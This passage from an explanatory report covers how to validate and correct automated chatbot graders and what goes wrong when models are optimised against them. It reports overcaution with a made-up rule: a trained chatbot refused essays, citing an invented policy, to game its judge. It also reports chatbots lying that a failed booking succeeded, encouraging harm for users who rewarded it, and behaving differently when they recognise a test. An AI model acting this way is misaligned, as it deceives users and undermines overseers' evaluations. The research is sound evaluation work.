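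Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain these changes. Phang and colleagues conclude that the link between particular features of the conversations and harm remains unclear.

### Advice that people follow

A conversation can improve someone's mood without doing lasting good. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that brief chatbot conversations on emotional topics made people happier in the moment. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and contacted them again two to three weeks later (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison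 group discussed hobbies.

Of the participants who discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The personal-matter group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation, but there was no detectable difference by the follow-up. In each group, symptoms of anxiety or depression worsened meaningfully for between 6% and 8% of participants.

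A developer who counted followed advice as a success would have reported a high success rate, but the users were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. People who followed advice reported greater gains in well-being than those who didn't, but this difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies, so it may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions.

The researchers also scored the transcripts with automated graders. The overall sycophancy score had no detectable relationship with whether people followed the advice. Two of its components, flattery and seeking the user's validation, were related to it, but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after the main analysis. People's stated intentions strongly predicted whether they followed the advice. Participants followed advice that a grader rated high-stakes about as often as trivial advice,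 so rare bad advice on a serious matter could do real damage.

The trial can't show whether a grader's harm score predicts harm, because the researchers used the grader to screen out replies it flagged before participants saw them. They trained a small model on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, then had it check every reply. If the model flagged one, the software generated another. A later manual review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of replies, and 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply without the filter.

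The grader distinguished safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy, but that test left out the middle level of the five-level harm scale, where the hardest cases are likely to be. Its accuracy was 70% when it had to choose among all five levels. These figures measure agreement with professionals' judgments of the text. Removing the flagged replies was clearly right for the participants, but it meant the study could not compare people who received such advice with people who didn't.

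### Predicting feedback with a surrogate index

Outcomes take time to collect, and developers often want to estimate a new version's effect before they have them. A surrogate index makes this estimate from the new version's grader scores, based on how past scores related to the outcome. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues applied this method from economics to a question-answering chatbot at Amazon. They used it to predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which fewer than 5% of replies received.

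A grader gave each reply six scores, for qualities such as relevance, completeness and whether the sources supported it. Call these scores s, and let m(s) be the average rating that past replies with those scores received. The predicted effect of the update is

(average of m(s) across the new version's replies) − (average of m(s) across the old version's replies).

Suppose past ratings show that the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.30 + 0.40 × support + 0.20 × completeness, with both scores running from 0 to 1. A new version raises average support from 0.60 to 0.75 but lowers completeness from 0.70 to 0.65. The predicted change is

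0.40 × 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.05,

or five percentage points more approval. The calculation needs ratings only for the past replies, so a developer can make it before any user sees the new version.

The method's main assumptions are that the update affects ratings only through the measured scores, that the relationship between scores and ratings stays the same, and that the old and new versions face comparable users and questions. Zhao and colleagues compared February with March without randomly assigning users to versions. The number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616, so the mix of users and questions may well have changed.

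The update included extra source articles for one topic. The table compares the effect estimated from users' actual ratings with the effect estimated from the surrogate index. The number of replies behind each estimate is in brackets.

| | Users' ratings | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the targeted topic | −0.362 (200) | −0.029 (1,264) |
| Sample of all questions | +0.164 (134) | −0.059 (3,302) |

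For the targeted topic, both estimates suggest that the update made things worse, although one is 12 times as large as the other. For all questions, they disagree on whether the update made things better or worse. Zhao and colleagues trust the index more because it covers replies that nobody rated, whereas people who leave ratings may have unusually strong feelings. But the index's measure of what users like is based on those same ratings, so applying it to more replies doesn't correct for the missing opinions of users who never rate.

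The raw share of thumbs-up among all ratings fell from 17% in February to 15% in March, which fits the index's negative estimate better than the positive estimate from 134 rated replies. But February had only 58 ratings, so a change this small could easily be chance, and the results don't establish which estimate was right.

The researchers then used the index to assess a revised version before release. They generated new replies to questions users had already asked, scored them and predicted a small improvement of 0.029. This is an easy way to choose which version to try next, but the improvement is unconfirmed until users rate the new replies.

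### When the index gives the wrong answer

Suppose a new version takes 30 seconds to answer instead of 3, but its replies get the same six scores. The index predicts no change, yet users may well give more thumbs-down because they are tired of waiting. The first assumption then fails because the delay affects ratings without changing the scores. The developer could add response time to the index, but the index might still omit other influences, such as tone or a confusing button.

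The second assumption can fail even if the chatbot's replies stay the same. Suppose most past users asked simple questions about rules, which a well-supported answer usually resolved, but many new users want a refund. An equally well-supported answer may tell them they can't have one, and they will be less pleased than the index predicts.

People's judgments of a chatbot can also change as they use it more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Changes in how useful and competent they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether the model adapted its replies to them. An index based on people's first conversations could therefore be wrong about regular users, even if the grader accurately scores the conversations of both new and regular users.

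An index that predicted thumbs ratings perfectly would have the same faults as those ratings, including favorable ratings for conversations that may disempower users. A developer could instead use a later outcome, such as whether the user's problem came back or how they felt about a decision a month later, but would need to collect that outcome for at least some past conversations.

The best check would use past A/B tests that weren't used to build the index. For each test, the developer would predict the new version's effect from its scores, then compare the prediction with the measured difference in outcomes. One correct prediction could be luck, especially if it covers only the direction of the effect. Twenty comparisons would give a much better idea of how large the errors are and which kinds of update cause them.

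## Finding grader errors and correcting for them

A developer can find out how often a grader is wrong by having people label some of the conversations it has scored, and can then use the error rates to correct the grader's averages. Both steps treat people's labels as correct, so if the grader is meant to measure user satisfaction, the labels should come from the users themselves.

### How to audit a grader

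Take a grader that flags harmful conversations. An audit has four steps:

1. **Draw a random sample that includes unflagged conversations.** Reading only the flagged ones shows how many flags are false alarms, but not how many harmful conversations the grader missed.
2. **Label the sample blind.** The labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict or know which chatbot wrote the replies, because either could influence them.
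3. **Estimate the errors separately for each topic, language and chatbot.** A grader that is right about 94% of 900 English conversations and 54% of 100 Turkish ones is right 90% of the time overall, but it is almost useless in Turkish.
4. **Repeat the audit when the grader or the chatbot changes.** If only the grader has changed, the developer can run the new one on the conversations that people have already labelled. A new chatbot writes new replies, which need new labels.

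Harmful conversations are usually rare, so a simple random sample may contain hardly any. The developer can instead sample the flagged and unflagged conversations separately, then scale up the results. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 9,500 |
| Labelled by people | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful, according to the labels | 120 (60%) | 4 (1%) |
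| Estimated harmful conversations in total | 300 | 95 |

The grader caught about 300 of 395 harmful conversations, a sensitivity of 76%. A developer who forgot to scale up the results would calculate 120 / 124, or 97%.

Even the 76% sensitivity is a rough estimate because it depends on four missed cases. The true share of harmful conversations among the unflagged ones could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.5%, which would put the sensitivity between 92% and 55%. Labelling more unflagged conversations would narrow this range.

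### Why agreement between two judges isn't enough

Checking a judge against another judge is much cheaper than checking it against people, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of conversations. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every conversation, including the 20% they both get wrong. Adding more judges doesn't solve this. In Soumik's test, four of the five judges favoured markdown, so a majority vote among them would probably favour it too.

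Disagreement between judges can reveal unclear instructions. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) graded replies to counselling clients who were arguing against change. When two judges from different model families decided whether a reply kept the client's goal alive, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.33. The researchers then required the judge to quote the words that did so, and kappa rose to 0.60.

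They also compared the judge with experts. On a separate scale from 0 to 3 for how well counsellors responded to the client's feelings and position, the judge's scores averaged 1.56 in sessions that experts had rated highly and 0.49 in those they had rated poorly. This is better evidence of validity than agreement between judges, but it applies only to that scale. The judges could still share errors about the client's goal, so it was sensible to have trained people recheck the scores as well.

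### Correcting a yes-or-no grader

Suppose a grader labels 80% of conversations "good". It recognises 90% of the good ones (its sensitivity) and 70% of the bad ones (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

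Here it gives (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%.

For example, a grader might score 1,200 conversations, of which 1,000 are good. If it passes 900 of the good ones and 60 of the 200 bad ones, it passes 960 in total, or 80%. Because it wrongly rejects 100 and wrongly passes 60, its total is 40 below the true number of good conversations.

The same grader would overrate a worse chatbot. If only half of the chatbot's conversations were good, the grader would pass 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. An improvement from 50% to 83% would therefore raise the raw score only from 60% to 80%. With these error rates, the raw score is correct only when 75% of conversations are good.

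The correction can give impossible answers. If the grader had passed 25% of conversations, the estimate would be −8%. This could be due to chance, or the error rates may have been measured on different kinds of conversations. For rare problems, such as signs of psychosis, even a tiny error in the specificity can throw the estimate off by more than the true rate.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

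The developer knows the sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of labels, and this uncertainty has to widen the interval around the corrected rate. If t is the corrected rate and p the observed rate in n conversations, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1),

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good conversations that people labelled. With 10,000 graded conversations and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 92%. An interval based only on the raw score would run from 79.2% to 80.8%. It would look far more precise, but it wouldn't even contain the corrected estimate.

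Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates, using 1,000 test cases and 200 labels. The raw score's 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Choosing which conversations people label can narrow the margin. The researchers' rule for dividing the labels would call for about 60 bad conversations and 140 good ones here, which would reduce the margin from 8.6 points to 7.7. The developer could first run a small pilot to estimate error rates roughly, then decide which kind of conversation needs more labels.

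A developer with 200 human labels might do better to ignore the grader's average. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen conversations and called 83% of them good, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that, when a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be worthwhile, and higher still if nearly all conversations are good or nearly all are bad. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, so whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the task as well as the grader. A grader that isn't accurate enough can still help people find failures among thousands of conversations.

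### How a correction can reverse a ranking

A grader may make more errors with one chatbot than with another. Suppose chatbot B formats its bad answers so neatly that the grader often passes them:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that are good | 80% | 75% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Grader's raw score | 74% | 80% |
| Corrected with an average specificity of 0.70 | 73% | 83% |
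| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 80% | 75% |

B's raw score is 6 points higher than A's, although A is better. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widens the gap to 10 points, because the formula divides it by 0.60. The correction puts A ahead only if it uses separate error rates for each chatbot.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and correcting both scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

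The judge's error rates already showed that it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, where 0 means that the judge passes wrong answers as often as right ones. Correcting the two models' scores separately removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

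A shared correction can mislead even when two models have similar values of J. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, and the models' true scores were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A developer therefore can't label one chatbot's conversations and assume that the resulting error rates apply to its successor. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

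### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it combines a large set of conversations that only the grader has scored with a smaller set that people have labelled too. The estimate is

grader's mean on all conversations + mean of (human score − grader's score) on the labelled sample.

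If the grader's mean is 0.80 and the mean difference is −0.06, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74. The method also works for numerical ratings, as long as people and the grader use the same scale.

With N graded conversations and n labelled ones, the standard error is approximately

√(s_g²/N + s_d²/n),

where s_g is the standard deviation of the grader's scores and s_d that of the differences. Suppose there are 10,000 graded conversations and 300 labelled ones. In the labelled sample, the grader passed 30 conversations that people failed and failed 12 that people passed, so the mean difference is (12 − 30) / 300 = −0.06. The standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.37, which give a standard error of 0.022 and a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.78.

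The 300 human labels alone would have given a margin of about 5 points instead of 4.3, so the grader helps a little. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample, so running the grader on another million conversations would barely reduce the margin.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when it is less informative. Its estimate is

human mean on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's mean on all conversations − grader's mean on the labelled sample).

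When λ is 1, PPI++ is the same as the original method. If the grader's scores are unrelated to people's, λ falls to about 0, which leaves the average of the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ used labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the conversations being measured. If people labelled only difficult conversations, half of them good, the earlier grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 would pass 60% of them, so the mean difference between the human labels and the grader's would be −0.10. Adding that difference to a raw score of 0.80 on ordinary conversations would give an estimate of 0.70, but the true share of good conversations would be 0.83.

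The formula based on sensitivity and specificity still works when the mix of good and bad conversations changes, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, because difficult conversations can also be harder to grade. Drawing a fresh random sample avoids having to choose between assumptions.

### When several answers are defensible

The corrections so far assume that each conversation has one true label, but an expert may find more than one acceptable. Suppose ten career advisers must say whether the chatbot's reply to Tom was helpful. The letter was good, but the reply ignored his finances, so "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. Six advisers choose "yes" and four choose "no". The same vote can hide very different opinions:

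| What the advisers think | Vote | Advisers who consider "no" reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Six accept only "yes" and four accept only "no" | 6 to 4 | 4 of 10 |
| All ten accept either answer | 6 to 4 | 10 of 10 |

The majority label is "helpful", and the full vote is the same, whether four or ten of the advisers would accept "no". A developer who wants to improve any reply that most advisers could reasonably call unhelpful needs to know which number is correct, and can't learn that even from the full vote.

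*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing an automated judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the usual method, each rater chooses one answer, and researchers pick the judge that agrees best with those choices. The other method lets raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The usual method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse at jobs such as filtering content. In a test of toxicity ratings, it ranked the best judge second from last.

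The existing datasets recorded only one answer from each person, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model which other answers people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions. Their results therefore show that the usual method can pick a bad judge, but not how often it does so in practice.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "both answers are reasonable" and explain when to use it. Alternatively, raters can tick every answer they would accept. A developer who already has ratings with only one answer each can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and use them to estimate the rest. In the experiments, a subset of 100 worked almost as well as complete data.

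### Whether a judge can replace a human annotator

A fair comparison sets the judge against individual annotators, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn it into a formal test:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and counts how often the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does. The researcher also counts how often that person does at least as well as the judge.
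3. A statistical test compares the two shares, with an allowance in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers and 20 for experts.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, if one annotator calls a reply harmful but the judge and the other two annotators call it harmless, the judge does better than that annotator on that item.

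Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on ten datasets. With plain instructions, no model passed at comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries. When the prompt included four worked examples, some models passed on summaries. GPT-4o passed overall at judging replies meant to give queer young people emotional support. But when the researchers split that task into ten aspects, every model did well on sensitivity and failed on four others, so an overall pass can hide serious weaknesses.

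The allowance also lets a judge pass when it does worse than an expert. With an allowance of 20 points, a judge can pass if it does at least as well as the expert on 70% of items, even if the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. A developer using a grader for suicide risk might reasonably set the allowance to zero.

The original test is hard to apply when different people have labelled different items, as often happens with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one with the judge's and measuring how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the data rules out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

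The researchers tried 18 judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95, or 47%. The researchers advise using the test only where agreement between people, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. The annotators who rated the quality of ChatGPT interactions had a kappa of 0.13, which is below that threshold.

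Both tests reward agreement with annotators, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as they do can pass easily. If the clinicians and the judge all miss the same subtle sign of danger, replacing a clinician with the judge won't increase disagreement.

### Stress tests

A developer can look for some errors without collecting new labels, by editing a transcript in a way that should have a known effect on the score:

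| Change | What a sound grader should do |
|---|---|
| Grade the same transcript again | Give nearly the same score |
| Swap the order of two conversations | Choose the same one |
| Pad the replies with repetition | Give no extra credit |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | Keep its verdict |
| Plant a known fault | Lower the score |

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges scored each reply ten times. The scores varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties.

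Developers can test whether a grader detects important errors by planting one in a conversation. For example, they could take a conversation in which the chatbot correctly warns a user that he will lose his bonus, and change only the warning, so that it says he will keep it. If the grader gives both versions 5 out of 5, it has missed the error.

A developer shouldn't use the share of planted faults that a grader catches as its real-use sensitivity in the correction formula, because people tend to plant errors they already know about, which may be easier to spot than the chatbot's own. Varying where the planted fault appears helps, since a grader that catches a dangerous statement in the last reply may miss the same statement 20 turns earlier.

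### Mistakes in running the test

A misconfigured test can also produce wrong scores. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 19 days earlier, because of a misconfiguration. The table shows the corrected scores, adjusted for answer length.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |
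| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI didn't explain in its correction notice what was misconfigured or repeat the original scores, so readers can't tell from the notice how much the mistake mattered. But it dated the correction and marked the affected table, so anyone who used the earlier figures can see that they should check them.

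Comparing scores across documents can mislead even when each test ran as intended. OpenAI's August document lists an adjusted score of 54.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, but the Astra card lists 60.5. Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore 4.2 points using the Astra card's figure and 10.7 points using the August figure. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model. It also advises against comparing safety scores across cards, because graders, policies and test sets change.

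An audit of the grader may not catch a mistake in how the test was run. If a wrong setting cuts off the chatbot's answers, human labellers and the grader may agree that the answers are poor. The developer has to read some transcripts and check that they are complete. Running an older model with a known score alongside the new one would also help, because an unexpected change in the older model's score would point to a problem with the test.

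## What happens when models are trained or chosen by grader score

An audit measures how accurate a grader is on the conversations in the audit's sample. If a developer then uses the grader to pick the highest-scoring of many versions of a chatbot, or trains a chatbot to score higher, the resulting conversations will tend to be ones the grader overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

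### Choosing the top scorer

Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an independent random error. The winner is probably better than average, but it has probably also had a lucky error. If quality and error are normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of a version with score s is

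average quality + (s − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e the variance of the error. If these are equal, the fraction is one half, so on average only half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The table gives the lead over the average version, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Versions compared | Winner's apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
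| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Choosing by score still works here, because the winner's real lead keeps growing. The developer only has to avoid treating the winning score as accurate. If the errors come from which conversations happened to be in the test, grading the winner again on new ones will give a fairer estimate.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose that, among ordinary replies of 100 to 300 words, longer ones are better. A grader that rewards length will match people's ratings well, but training can push the chatbot to 900 words, where readers are bored and the score is still rising. Rewarding agreement can cause the same problem. If most users who ask for confirmation are right, a grader that rewards agreement will do well in an audit, but training will teach the chatbot to agree with the users who are wrong as well.

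### When more selection makes replies worse

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with preference models, which they call reward models. Human labels are expensive, so they had a large preference model stand in for people. Smaller ones learned from its choices between pairs of replies. A chatbot then wrote n replies to each prompt, the researchers kept the one that a small model scored highest, and the large model scored that reply. Its average score followed the formula

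R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the gain over an ordinary reply, and d measures how far selection has moved the replies away from the chatbot's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β how fast the small model's errors eat into it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Replies to choose from (n) | d | Real gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
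| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at about 150 replies, and after that a higher score from the small model means a worse reply. Independent errors like those in the first example couldn't cause this fall. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000. When they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, the real score also rose and then fell. Preference models trained on more comparisons gave better results and less overoptimisation.

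*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate preference model. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

More labels allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the preference model and K is d². By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, although these again used a large model in place of people.

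### Judges that approve of refusals

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with language-model judges. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. One smaller judge agreed closely with it on ordinary replies (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88). Yet when the researchers trained chatbots to score well with judges of this kind, most of the chatbots reached the top score from their own judge while their score from the large one fell. Giving the judge a rubric for each request raised the agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent this.

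Judges that reasoned before scoring didn't solve the problem. The chatbots they trained also scored highly with the large judge, but at least one did so with a trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all 100 replies the researchers inspected, and the strategy still worked after they rewrote the large judge's instructions to target it.

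The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this chatbot's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The trick may work less well on newer judges, but the judges' agreement on ordinary replies did not reveal this weakness.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when talking to users who rewarded this.

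The harm occurred even when only 2% of the simulated therapy clients rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those clients from their background and gave good advice to everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of those clients.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of their trips. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

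The study by Williams and colleagues shows that developers can't rely on a well-behaved majority of users to stop a model from learning bad behaviour in training. It doesn't measure how common users who reward bad behaviour are, because it used simulated users designed to reward it.

### Imitating everyday conversation

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) could check a judge's scores against real human replies. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. For two versions, a judge set the reward by comparing the model's reply with the person's actual one for similar meaning and complete information. Two other versions learned to make the actual reply more probable. Two annotators then chose between the model's reply and the real one, without knowing which was which.

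| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply (closer to 0 is better) | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | None |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | None |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The models had learned to write long, overly polite replies, repeat earlier turns and offer several possible answers in brackets. Adding a reward based on length led to other tricks. Reasoning helped each model do better on its own training objective, so it made the judge-trained model worse and the other model better.

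The researchers checked the judge they used for training against human ratings only indirectly. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings of 50 examples, and the cheaper judge used for training correlated above 0.5 with Claude. But two correlations of 0.5 are compatible with any correlation from −0.5 to 1 between the cheaper judge and people. The tricks worked less well on Claude, so a stronger judge might have delayed the problem.

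### Warmer counsellors who let the goal slip

Chen and colleagues' study of simulated counselling involved a subtler trade-off. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should respect the client's position (attunement) without dropping the goal (persistence). The researchers trained three models on pairs of replies in which the rejected reply was confrontational. A judge then compared each trained model with its original on 142 test conversations. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no change.

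| Model | Wins on persistence | Wins on attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |

Persistence fell in all three models, while attunement clearly rose in only two. In one example, a client says he has only five or six beers in an evening. The original model points out that this can still be binge drinking, but the trained one replies "That's a good point" and drops the concern. Instructing the original Qwen3-8B to respect the client's position raised attunement more than training did, to 81%, with no clear loss of persistence. The loss therefore came from the training, and a model can become more attuned without becoming less persistent.

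Three people with counselling training checked the judge on 50 comparisons. Where there was a clear winner, their majority verdict matched the judge's 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. They agreed poorly with one another on the persistence of single replies (average kappa 0.13). It's also unclear how much the loss matters, because the judge's persistence scores were slightly higher in real sessions that experts had rated poorly. The study is good evidence that rewarding one quality can change another, but weaker evidence that the trained models were worse counsellors.

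### A/B tests as selection

Developers can favour a trait without training on it. If they release an update only when an A/B test shows that more users come back, they keep the changes that increase retention and discard the rest. Traits that tend to accompany retention, such as flattery, can then build up over many updates.

Suppose a developer tests 50 small updates and releases the 25 that increase retention. If the updates' effects on retention and flattery have a correlation of just 0.3, the 25 together will raise flattery by about six times the typical effect of one update, even though no single test would show much change.

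This pressure is limited because each test decides only whether to release one update, which influences the chatbot far less than training on thousands of comparisons. Engineers also design updates for a purpose, and making a chatbot more useful will bring people back too. A developer could block much of the drift toward sycophancy by rejecting any update that measurably increases it.

Developers' own statements only partly support the argument. OpenAI tracks return visits, and The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success under the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* highlights record numbers of daily and weekly users. These sources show that retention matters to OpenAI, but not how much it counts when the company decides whether to release an update. OpenAI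 could measure the pressure by checking whether the updates that increased retention in past tests also increased sycophancy.

Like retention, thumbs ratings are a signal of this kind, and OpenAI used them to train GPT-4o, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

### Models that reason about their grades

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The company suggests treating tests in which this happens much like tests the model saw during training.

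Suppose a chatbot replies safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the test conversations, it will score 94.5%. A successor that recognises 80% of them will score 97.2%, although both reply safely to real users only 90% of the time.

In simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

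OpenAI also compared the two models on only the coding tasks where neither showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but OpenAI could detect awareness only when a model wrote it down, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

### Partial remedies

A developer can keep one grader out of training and stop training when the scores it gives no longer rise. This would have caught the failures of the simpler judges in Liu's experiments, but not the invented policies. The held-out grader also becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model.

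Using different graders for training and evaluation prevents a chatbot from scoring well just by matching one judge's quirks. Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write replies, label the training data and evaluate the results. When they changed the labelling and evaluation judges, the figures for Qwen3-8B changed little, to 41% for persistence and 58% for attunement. But judges from different families can still share a bias, such as the preference for markdown.

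Fresh human labels let the developer retrain the grader on the chatbot's latest replies, including any that exploit the grader in new ways. Gao and colleagues calculate, but didn't test, that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Fresh labels won't fix an error that the labellers share. If labellers prefer sycophantic advice, the retrained grader will keep rewarding it unless some of the labels come from users who have found out how the advice turned out.

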